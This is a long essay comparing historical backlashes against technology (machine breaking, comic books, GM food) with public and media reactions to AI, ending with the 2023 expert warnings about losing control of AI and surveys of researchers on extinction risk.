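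Binfield (2004) argues that machines were not the main threat to these workers. War with Napoleon had closed export markets, and famine had made food expensive. The movement ended after the government lifted its trade restrictions, food prices fell and some employers made concessions. But the government also sent in troops and spies and made frame breaking punishable by death. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Because relief and repression came at nearly the same time, the end of the riots doesn't show how much the machines had mattered.

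Many people who took part had no textile job to lose. Randall reports that only two of the several people soldiers killed after an attack on Burton's mill were cotton workers. The others included miners, a baker and a glazier. When news came in May 1812 that an assassin had killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, a crowd paraded through Nottingham with a band for two hours. Expected economic loss explains the croppers' actions well, but those of the baker and the Nottingham crowd fit better with loyalty to neighbors or anger at the country's rulers.

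### What happened to the weavers' wages

The best wage records concern the handloom weavers, whose trade the steam loom eventually destroyed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, brought together figures for the cotton industry, with wages in old pence (240 to the pound):

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly wage of handloom weavers | 240 | 99 |
| Weekly wage of cotton factory workers | 121 | 124 |
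| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |

A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

Handloom weavers certainly lost income, but steam looms can't have caused all of the loss. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 steam looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers, whose wages had already been falling for years. Weaving was easy to learn and people kept entering the trade while pay fell, so overcrowding and the wartime slump probably caused much of the early decline. Steam looms spread widely only in the 1820s, and by 1830 the weekly wage was down to 75 pence.

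Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who found that workers stopped resisting spinning machines after riots in 1779 because the growing trade soon gave displaced people other work. Much of that work was in weaving. When machines later displaced the weavers, no other industry was growing fast enough to take them in. This difference in job prospects explains both reactions. Familiarity with machines might explain why protests over spinning faded, but not why the weavers protested after living alongside machinery for decades.

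The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he revised this opinion in a new chapter of his main book. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' poverty probably changed his mind, although they found no single event that did. If they are right, workers recognized the harm before the leading expert of the day, which is a reason not to assume the public is wrong whenever it disagrees with experts.

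Living standards eventually rose, but Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared gains to about 1850, when a weaver aged 20 in 1806 would have been 64.

### Captain Swing and the threshing machines

In 1830 farm laborers across southern and eastern England rioted and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". According to the encyclopedia entry *Swing riots*, they wanted higher wages, lower tithes (payments to the church) and the removal of threshing machines. Threshing separates grain from its husks, and doing it by hand supplied up to half of the laborers' winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

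Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They located machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 and farming surveys, then compared these locations with those of some 3,000 riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

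Such a comparison can mislead because farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or because something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on soils lighter than clay. Clay therefore discouraged the use of machines for reasons unrelated to the laborers' anger.

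The method, called instrumental variables, divides the effect of clay on riots by the effect of clay on machines. After adjustment for other differences, a parish that was all clay had 0.218 fewer riots and 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with no clay:

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine

That seems far too many riots for one machine, and gaps in the records probably explain the high figure. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of these, or 11%. If the records missed machines at the same rate everywhere, there were about nine machines for every one recorded, and each added about 0.7 riots. That is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

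The calculation also assumes that clay soil affected riots only through machines. Parishes with clay soil were similar to others in population density, share of farm workers and unrest before 1830, which supports the assumption. Wheat districts could still have had other troubles in 1830 that contributed to the riots. An earlier version of the study, *Rage against the machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2018), also linked machines to riots, using suitability for wheat and access to water power instead of clay.

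The 2018 version quotes an opposing view from the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who wrote that the role of workers' fear of replacement "has been greatly exaggerated". That view may be partly right. Only about 5% of parishes had a recorded machine, so roughly nine in ten rioting parishes had none on record. Unrecorded machines must account for some of these riots, but a poor harvest and news of revolution in France probably contributed too.

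As in the cotton industry, the availability of other work made a difference. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing center as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth consider these results only suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples.

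Farmers across the country agreed to the rioters' demands for higher wages, but many then broke their promises, according to *The Swing riots that helped change England*, an article in the left-wing newspaper Morning Star. A special commission passed 252 death sentences. Where riots had broken out, though, farmers afterwards avoided installing new machines of any kind.

### Frey's defense of machine breaking

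The economist Carl Benedikt Frey concludes from this history that people resist technology that replaces them, with good reason. In *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* (Frey, 2019), he writes that the Luddites "were right to fight back" because they were not going to share in the gains. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker grew by 46% while average real wages stagnated. Frey expects AI to provoke a similar reaction, and notes that Donald Trump made his largest gains over the previous Republican candidate in communities where firms had installed the most robots.

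The election result is weaker evidence than the threshing study because robots are most common in manufacturing towns, which had other reasons for discontent, such as competition from Chinese imports. A cropper could also have been right to fight for his living even if cheaper cloth made England better off. Frey more or less accepts this. He thinks blocking new technology would damage long-term growth, so he asks governments to soften the transition instead.

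Frey's rule also applies to only some opponents of AI today. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, most adults expected AI to do them more harm than good, but fewer than a third of employed people worried about their own job. Many opponents of AI therefore resemble the baker at Burton's mill more than the croppers.

### Comic books and Wertham's evidence

Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated troubled children, published *Seduction of the Innocent* in 1954. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric* recounts his claims that comic books caused juvenile delinquency, that Batman and Robin's partnership had homosexual overtones, and that Wonder Woman's golden lasso was perverse. The same year, a US Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on comics and delinquency.

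Congress passed no law against comics, but publishers censored themselves through a new body, the Comics Code Authority. Its rules covered drug use, the punishment of criminals and respect for authority. *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (CBLDF, 2013), from a group that defends comics against censorship, says the code nearly destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics.

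The library scholar Carol Tilley later went through Wertham's papers, looking for letters from librarians, and discovered that his case notes did not match his book. Wertham had changed children's ages, distorted their words and left out other causes of their behavior, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*. In one case, Tilley found, he merged two teenage boys into a single patient and omitted their remark that they found Tarzan and the Sub-Mariner more attractive than Batman. But she told Boing Boing (2013) that some of the evidence was unaltered.

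Even accurate notes would not have supported Wertham's conclusion. He saw children who were already in trouble and did not compare them with other children. More than nine in ten American children read comics at the time, so most delinquents would have read them even if comics had no effect.

The campaign against comics clearly showed concern, hostility and disproportion, three of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic. It was disproportionate because it blamed comics for a national crime problem on evidence that could not show any effect. Comics publishers were also the kind of weak target that Cohen thought a successful panic needs.

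Consensus took longer to form. Files at the University of Minnesota Libraries show that the Child Study Association of America had recognized benefits in reading comics but hardened its position as the controversy grew. It is uncertain whether the alarm was volatile. It was not sudden, since critics had attacked comics since 1940, but it did fade after 1954. People may have moved on to television, as Orben's cycle would predict, or the code may have removed the comics that upset them.

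Parents who believed Wertham's warnings about comics were not necessarily irrational. He was a psychiatrist with years of clinical experience, and Tilley did not publish evidence of the alterations until 2012. By Greco and Brown's stricter definition, many of these parents made an honest mistake and did not take part in a panic. The senators had less excuse, because the sociologist Frederic Thrasher had criticized Wertham's methods in print in 1949.

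### Genetically modified food

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering its DNA in the laboratory, for example so that maize produces its own insecticide or soybeans survive weedkiller. The first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe in 1996. Earlier that year the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after assuring the public for years that beef was safe. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. In 2015 it let member states ban growing GM crops, and more than half did.

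*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people ate very little of it. Rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease and food allergies did not diverge in a way that GM food could explain. A French study that reported tumors in rats fed GM maize drew worldwide attention in 2012, but the journal retracted it a year later because the study had used too few rats, of a breed prone to tumors.

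Some other complaints had a better basis. Weeds became resistant where farmers sprayed the same weedkiller on resistant crops year after year, and the National Academies called this a major agricultural problem.

In a 2015 Pew Research Center comparison, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered GM food safe to eat, versus 37% of American adults.

#### Slovic on dread and unfamiliar risks

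In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation for such gaps. He described studies in which experts and members of the public ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, ranked nuclear power 1st and X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year. Lay people could also estimate deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgments of risk depended on other qualities, which clustered into two groups. Slovic called the first group dread. A risk scores high on dread if it seems catastrophic, hard to control and involuntary, and if the people who bear it are not the people who benefit. The second group concerns how unknown a risk is, such as whether it is new, invisible, slow to do harm or not yet understood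 by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both, and DNA technology scored very high on the second.

On this account, experts and the public disagree partly because they mean different things by "risk", which makes it harder to call the public's reaction disproportionate. A shopper who objects to taking a risk without being asked, so that a seed company can profit, has a complaint that a count of deaths would miss. But dread is not evidence that a food is poisonous, and unfamiliarity justifies caution only until someone has tested the food. By 2016 people had been testing and eating genetically modified crops for two decades, so the case for caution about the health effects of existing crops had become weak.

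#### Was it ever about health?

Some researchers think health was never the main issue. The sociologist Claire Marris and colleagues ran focus groups on GM crops in five European countries around 2000. Participants wanted to know why anyone needed these crops, who would profit, who had decided to allow them and who would be responsible if something went wrong. More safety studies would not have answered these questions. The early crops helped farmers and seed companies such as Monsanto but offered shoppers almost nothing.

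The public response to genetically modified insulin supports this view. Diabetics in Europe have injected insulin made by modified microbes since the 1980s, with little protest. If people had feared gene transfer itself, they should have objected to this use too.

Other evidence suggests that opposition to GM food was not only about corporate power. Researchers designed Golden Rice, a GM variety, to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and poor farmers could grow it without paying license fees. Greenpeace campaigned against it anyway, and in 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit to grow it, citing uncertainty about its safety. Seed companies also control many conventional hybrid seeds, which farmers must buy again every year, but these have attracted far less protest. People did object to corporate power, but they also feared that GM food was unsafe and felt that it was unnatural.

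Some of the opposition to GM food was also closed to evidence. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans and found that 71% of opponents wanted GM food prohibited no matter how large the benefits or how small the risks. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the most extreme opponents scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. This matters for the AI surveys, in which people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned. Their answers measure how much they think they know, and only a knowledge test could show whether they are right.

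### What these cases can tell us about AI

The most useful evidence comes from comparisons within each case. Spinners stopped rioting when they had other work, laborers near factory towns rioted less, and Europeans accepted modified microbes that made insulin but rejected modified soybeans. In each comparison, people judged a technology partly by what it did for them. If opponents of AI are similar, better jobs or visible benefits should reduce opposition more than advertising or reassurance. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work*, workers are more likely to gain from AI if employers use it to create new tasks, but even then they will need bargaining power to get their share.

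We cannot use famous cases to estimate how often alarms about technology prove false. People remember the campaign against comics as a backlash because it now looks foolish. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded gasoline would slowly poison the public, and the United States did not finish banning it from cars until 1996. Hardly anyone lists Henderson among the opponents of technology, because his alarm was correct and became ordinary public health policy. If ten alarms were right and ten were wrong, but people remember all the false ones and only two of the true ones, they will conclude that ten in twelve were false.

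A backlash can also change the outcome people later use to judge it. Nobody can observe how American children would have turned out if horror comics had stayed on sale. If governments restrict AI and no disaster follows, supporters will say the rules worked, and critics will say the danger was imaginary. Researchers can sometimes settle such disputes by comparing places that acted differently, as the National Academies did with North America and Europe. Such comparisons work for AI's effects on schools or jobs, which can differ between countries, but much less well for a danger that would affect every country at once.

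Caprettini and Voth warned in 2020 against directly comparing threshing machines with the technology of their own time. Threshing machines wiped out the main winter job of the largest group of workers in most English counties, whereas more recent technologies had spread gradually and displaced small groups such as telephone operators. AI could turn out to resemble either. Frey also points out that the Luddites had no vote. Opponents of AI can defeat a politician or demand a law, so fewer of them need to break machines, and a count of violent attacks would greatly understate how many people object.

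AI also changes much faster than the older technologies did. A GM maize variety that regulators approved in 1998 is essentially the same plant today, so evidence of its safety has accumulated for decades. Developers replace AI models within months, and the new ones can do things that the old ones could not. Even a careful study of a 2023 chatbot may be of little use in judging the risks of a 2026 agent that can spend its user's money.

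## News coverage after ChatGPT and the charge of panic

Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, some writers were calling the fear of AI a panic and largely blaming journalists for it. If they were right, news coverage should have grown more alarming, and the people who saw the most of it should have become the most afraid. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly in articles from 2022 to 2024.

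### Who made the charge

In May 2023, Grady and Castro divided tech panics into four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology, and critics warn of harms nobody has seen yet. In "Rising Panic", politicians repeat the warnings, threatened industries join in, and journalists compete to publish the most outlandish claims. "Deflating Fears" begins once people use the product and find the warnings exaggerated. In "Moving On", the critics turn to something newer. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in Rising Panic and expected the hysteria to get worse.

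This resembles Orben's cycle, but Orben's doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith, whereas Grady and Castro say many alarmists exaggerate because alarm brings in donations and sells books.

The best evidence for the charge of panic is errors that anyone can check. Vice ran a headline saying that AI would affect the jobs of 80% of American workers, when the research estimated that about 80% of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Senator Christopher Murphy said ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry. These were exaggerations, but a few examples can't show what most coverage was like.

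Grady and Castro recommended that lawmakers wait until the final stage of the cycle and then aim any new laws at actual harms. That stage begins only when the public has lost its fear, so lawmakers who followed this advice would act only after voters had stopped asking them to. One of the report's historical examples also suggests that fear can fade for reasons other than familiarity. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from recording because it worried that records would replace live players. It lifted the ban in return for royalties, so the musicians got used to records partly because they were now being paid for them.

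Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, made a narrower charge in her *Techdirt* review of 2023, which is mainly about warnings of human extinction. She saw a turning point when *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Other outlets then tried to outdo each other, she wrote, until *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June. She attributed the warnings' influence to about half a billion dollars from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donors can do the most good. The money may explain why the warnings spread so widely, but it doesn't show that they were false.

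A year later, Weiss-Blatt reported in Techdirt's *2024* that the panic had peaked and fallen. She cited the veto of SB-1047, a California bill that would have made AI developers liable for certain harms, and the regrets of a lead author of the European Union's AI Act, who thought the law might go too far. She also expected the incoming Trump administration to be less receptive to warnings of doom. Her evidence all concerns politicians and officials, while Pew found almost no change among the public.

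Weiss-Blatt calls both laws cautionary tales and objects to proposals for licensing AI developers or banning powerful open models. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) adds that existing laws on competition, discrimination, consumer protection and employment already apply to AI. This argument is separate from the charge of panic, since existing laws could be adequate or inadequate whether or not the public's fears are exaggerated.

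### The school bans of early 2023

Schools' reaction to ChatGPT is probably the best example of a short-lived alarm. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *2023* (2023), the year's first AI panic began soon after New Year's Day, when classrooms reopened. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January and dropped the ban in May.

*AI in Education in the Media* (Sidorkin, 2025) describes similar bans around the world and calls the episode a moral panic. Journalists wrote about an "arms race" and the death of the college essay. By mid-2023 educators were adapting, because the bans had not worked and some teachers had begun to see benefits. The International Baccalaureate, which runs a school diploma used in many countries, let students include AI-written material if they cited it. Sidorkin is the chief AI officer of a California university, so he has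 a professional interest in the view that schools were right to adapt.

The school bans on ChatGPT came suddenly and ended quickly, as the panic theory predicts, but evidence that students weren't cheating was not why schools lifted them. The bans were a poor remedy for a real problem, because a school can block a website on its own computers but not on a student's phone or at home. Sidorkin reports that worries about academic honesty remained in 2025. A temporary block also took little effort to impose or undo, and it gave teachers a few months to rethink their assignments.

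Public concern also outlasted the bans. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in education was still rising in 2026, three years after the alarm would have seemed over, judging by school rules and headlines.

### The Dutch test

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, ran the most direct test of whether the news was spreading fear. They collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that eleven Dutch news outlets published between January and October 2023. They also surveyed the same group of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times over those months. The first survey had 1,212 respondents and the last had 750.

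To measure tone, the researchers used software to translate every sentence that mentioned ChatGPT into English and classify it as positive, neutral or negative toward the chatbot. An article's score was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, so it could range from −1 to 1. The software's classifications agreed fairly well with a human reader's on a sample of 100 sentences.

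The researchers then estimated what each person had read. Respondents had said how many days a week they used each outlet. For each outlet, the researchers multiplied this number by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before the survey and by the average tone of those articles, and then added up the results:

exposure = sum over outlets of (days per week × number of articles × average tone)

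For example, a woman might read a newspaper five days a week and visit a news site two days a week. If the newspaper has run 20 articles with an average tone of −0.1 and the site has run 10 with an average tone of 0.2, her score is 5 × 20 × (−0.1) + 2 × 10 × 0.2 = −6, so her news was negative on balance. For the final test, the researchers calculated separate scores for negative, neutral and positive coverage and checked whether these predicted a person's opinion after allowing for that person's previous answer, age, education, use of other media and general optimism about technology.

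Coverage did not become more negative. Average tone stayed level, the share of negative sentences fell, and the share of neutral ones rose. The number of articles increased at first and then declined. The survey averages were as follows, with the two opinion questions put only to people who had heard of ChatGPT:

| 2023 | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
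| Effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Will make society worse (1) or better (7) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Dubèl and colleagues report a slight trend toward more positive opinions. Average opinion dipped slightly in the spring, then recovered by the fall to almost exactly its winter level. Their model showed an upward trend because it compared each answer with the same person's previous one, so in effect it started from the low point in March and April. The dip may have been very mild alarm, or it may have come from less enthusiastic people who were just then hearing of ChatGPT. The average stayed a little below 4, the middle of the scale, so the Dutch were mildly skeptical throughout.

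Exposure to negative news had no significant effect on opinion. The estimate was −0.01 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.04, which makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Exposure did affect whether people had heard of ChatGPT. The model predicted that 54% of otherwise average people who didn't yet know of it would learn of it by the next survey if their exposure was high, compared with 45% if it was low. Because the measure of exposure was good enough to detect this effect, the lack of a detectable effect on opinion is more informative.

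The measure was still rough, because a person who reads a newspaper every day may skip everything about AI. Errors of this kind tend to hide real effects. The researchers also did not analyze what television programs or social media posts said about ChatGPT, and they recruited their panel by quotas rather than at random.

The bigger limits are that the study covers one country for ten months, when few people had much experience with chatbots. American concern about AI jumped at about the same time, so the Dutch result can't be generalized to the United States. Dubèl and colleagues also note that they could not test whether the media drive a panic, because they found none. They suggest that a panic might still come once more children use chatbots, because earlier panics were usually about the young.

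### Newspapers in other countries

The strongest evidence of growing alarm comes from *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024), a study of headlines about AI in ten newspapers from the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The number of headlines rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 1,409 in the six months after. Positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%, although positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

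Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety", the impression that AI is an alien force outside human control. A headline scores higher if AI is its grammatical subject, if it describes AI doing something human such as thinking or wanting, or if it mentions dangers, the future or uncertainty. After ChatGPT's launch the index rose by 11% overall, falling by 7% in the five national newspapers but rising by 61% in the five regional ones. It started to decline in both groups in March 2023.

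The 61% rise is probably misleading. Sanguinetti and Palomo give separate figures for four of the five regional papers, whose scores rose by between 16% and 59%. The mix of papers had changed. The Spanish *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the lowest anxiety score of all ten papers, supplied roughly three-quarters of the regional headlines before the launch but only about a third afterwards, because papers such as the *Manchester Evening News* had begun to cover AI much more. The index also counts simple wording and pronouns as signs of anxiety because they are common in clickbait, so a plain headline can score as more anxious than a difficult one.

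A longer series shows much less change. For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) used software to score the emotional tone of 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets and their language about the future. Tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, while talk about the future became more positive. Paluch found no reliable overall drop in tone in the month after ChatGPT's launch. However, Paluch searched only for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and so missed articles that mentioned ChatGPT without using that phrase.

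Even a negative article about AI may reflect nothing more than the habits of the newspaper that printed it. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, therefore compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 articles that their search had found but that were mainly about something else. The articles came from English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East and ran from January 2022 to September 2024. The estimated chance that an article was negative was as follows:

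| | About AI | Mainly about something else |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33% | 41% |
| Other regions | 13–15% | 15–25% |

North American journalists wrote more negatively about AI than journalists elsewhere did, but they wrote even more negatively about other topics. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the press singled out AI for alarm.

Piper and Pearman also used language models to extract the moral of each story about AI. North American stories were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, such as a warning about risk or greed. Adjusting for their more negative tone reduced the gap to 5 points. The adjusted figure may be too low, because a journalist who worries about AI will write a more negative article, so the adjustment removes some of the gap caused by that worry as well as the part caused by generally negative coverage.

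Other researchers criticize journalists for accepting AI too readily. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the newspapers presented AI as unavoidable but its outcome as open. The newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons, which fits the charge of panic. But Magalhães thinks they served the interests of big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

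### Social media

Alarm can also spread through social media. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), the largest study of posts about AI, covers 668,000 posts from 20 Reddit forums about chatbots between October 2022 and December 2025. Overall, 38% of posts were negative and 20% positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% to 46%.

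These figures mostly measure users' complaints about a product rather than a backlash against AI. People join a forum about a chatbot because they use it, and many complain when it gets worse. One wave of anger came when OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, and some users felt they had lost a friend. A general fear of AI should have hurt OpenAI's competitor Anthropic too, but negative posts about Anthropic fell from 49% to 27% over the last two years of the study.

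*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) used a language model to classify 151,083 social media posts about AI's effects on society. It found no evidence of a systematic shift for or against AI over time. Misinformation and faked videos made up 13% of the discussion and education 11%, so people were discussing the familiar dangers without turning against the technology.

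Social media can also reveal a problem before officials or companies acknowledge it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tracked posts in the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The paper's method could have detected the increase by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly mentioned it.

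This finding bears on one of Grady and Castro's examples. In 2023 they criticized *The Brussels Times* for reporting that a man had killed himself after talking to a chatbot, and they likened the story to nineteenth-century claims that novels caused suicide. One death could not show that chatbots were to blame, but the resemblance to an old false alarm was a poor reason to dismiss the concern about chatbots. Unlike a novel, a chatbot replies to the person using it, and by 2024 a growing number of people were writing about their attachment to one.

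### How much of the public's concern came from the news?

The timing gives the panic theory some support. Newspapers published about five times as many AI headlines after ChatGPT's launch, and American concern jumped in the same months. The tone of the articles changed much less than their number. News may therefore have raised concern mainly by making people think about AI at all, as the Dutch results on awareness suggest. Someone who had never considered what AI might do to her job could begin to worry after reading a balanced article.

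Later events fit the theory less well. The anxiety index began to drop in March 2023, and Dutch outlets were publishing fewer articles about ChatGPT by that fall, yet American concern stayed at about the same level for three years. If sensational coverage had been keeping people afraid, their fear should have eased as the coverage subsided. The comparison is loose because the evidence of declining coverage comes mostly from European newspapers, while the polls are American.

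The charge of panic was partly right about 2023. Some headlines were absurd, and many schools adopted bans that they soon dropped. The content studies do not support the claim that the press as a whole turned alarmist and made the public alarmed too. They also can't rule out that a few famous stories, such as Roose's conversation with Bing, had a large effect, because averages over thousands of articles would not show it.

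These studies are even less useful for explaining the renewed rise in concern in 2026, because their data ends too early. Paluch's articles stop in December 2024, Piper and Pearman's stop three months earlier, and the Reddit posts end in December 2025. Articles about layoffs, electricity prices or lawsuits may well have become more negative since then, but the events they describe may also have become worse. Researchers would have to compare the coverage with independent records of each harm to distinguish a change in tone from a change in events. Dubèl and colleagues also recommend tracking which articles people open, which would replace the weakest part of their own method.

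## Fear that AI will escape human control

The most extreme fear about AI is that people will lose control of it, and that humanity will then die out or lose the power to decide its own future. This fear reached a wide audience in 2023, largely through two open letters signed by AI researchers and company heads.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, three DeepMind researchers and Bengio, a winner of computing's highest prize, among the signers. The institute's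 *FLI Open Letters* puts the number of signers at 31,810. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wasn't asking for an end to all AI research or for the withdrawal of existing products, but no leading laboratory paused.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a priority to keep AI from wiping out humanity, as it should with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organizers' announcement, lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that Meta's executives were missing.

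The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk doesn't estimate the risk, explain how AI could cause extinction or propose a policy. That made it easy to sign, so the signatures show that many experts took the risk seriously but not how large they thought it was. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either. This is a good reason to prepare for rare disasters, but it doesn't show that AI will cause one.

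### Were the warnings self-serving?

Some critics thought the warnings were exaggerated. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered existing systems far too limited to threaten humanity. Others, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, complained that talk of future catastrophe distracted people from harms that AI companies were already causing. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group, accused large companies of stoking fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors.

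The companies gave critics some grounds for suspicion. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, a few weeks before the pause letter appeared. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues called for oversight of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Everything OpenAI was selling at the time fell below that level. The three also warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports.

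But the charge doesn't explain why Altman was already warning about this before he had an AI product to sell. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his description of superintelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", which he wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI.

The idea that warnings about AI are marketing doesn't fit the employees very well either. In July 2026, 1,171 people who work at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. "This is not a marketing stunt", Coxon wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The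 AI Apocalypse?* (2026), adding that many executives tone down their fears in the press. People who give up a job at a leading laboratory are unlikely to be doing it to promote its products, though Coxon's word isn't proof of what executives believe.

TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

### An alarm that began with experts

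In Cohen's account, experts come in only after the press and moral campaigners have raised the alarm. With AI, experts and company heads raised the alarm and the press reported it. Unlike the editors and bishops of the 1960s, who condemned other people's children, the signers were warning about their own work.

An alarm that starts with experts can still be a panic. Wertham was a psychiatrist, and his warnings about comic books were wrong. But he was attacking an industry he didn't belong to, whereas Hinton and Bengio spent decades developing the methods they now fear. Their warnings deserve extra weight because people more often overrate the value of their life's work than its dangers. Still, knowing how to build a neural network doesn't make anyone good at predicting how governments and companies will use it.

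### What AI researchers think the risk is

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. They contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

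Only 15% of those invited took part, so worried researchers might be overrepresented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

People who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, so it is unlikely that committed activists produced the figure. The same result also makes the figure less informative. Some respondents may have written 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

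Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace answers that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before any mention of extinction.

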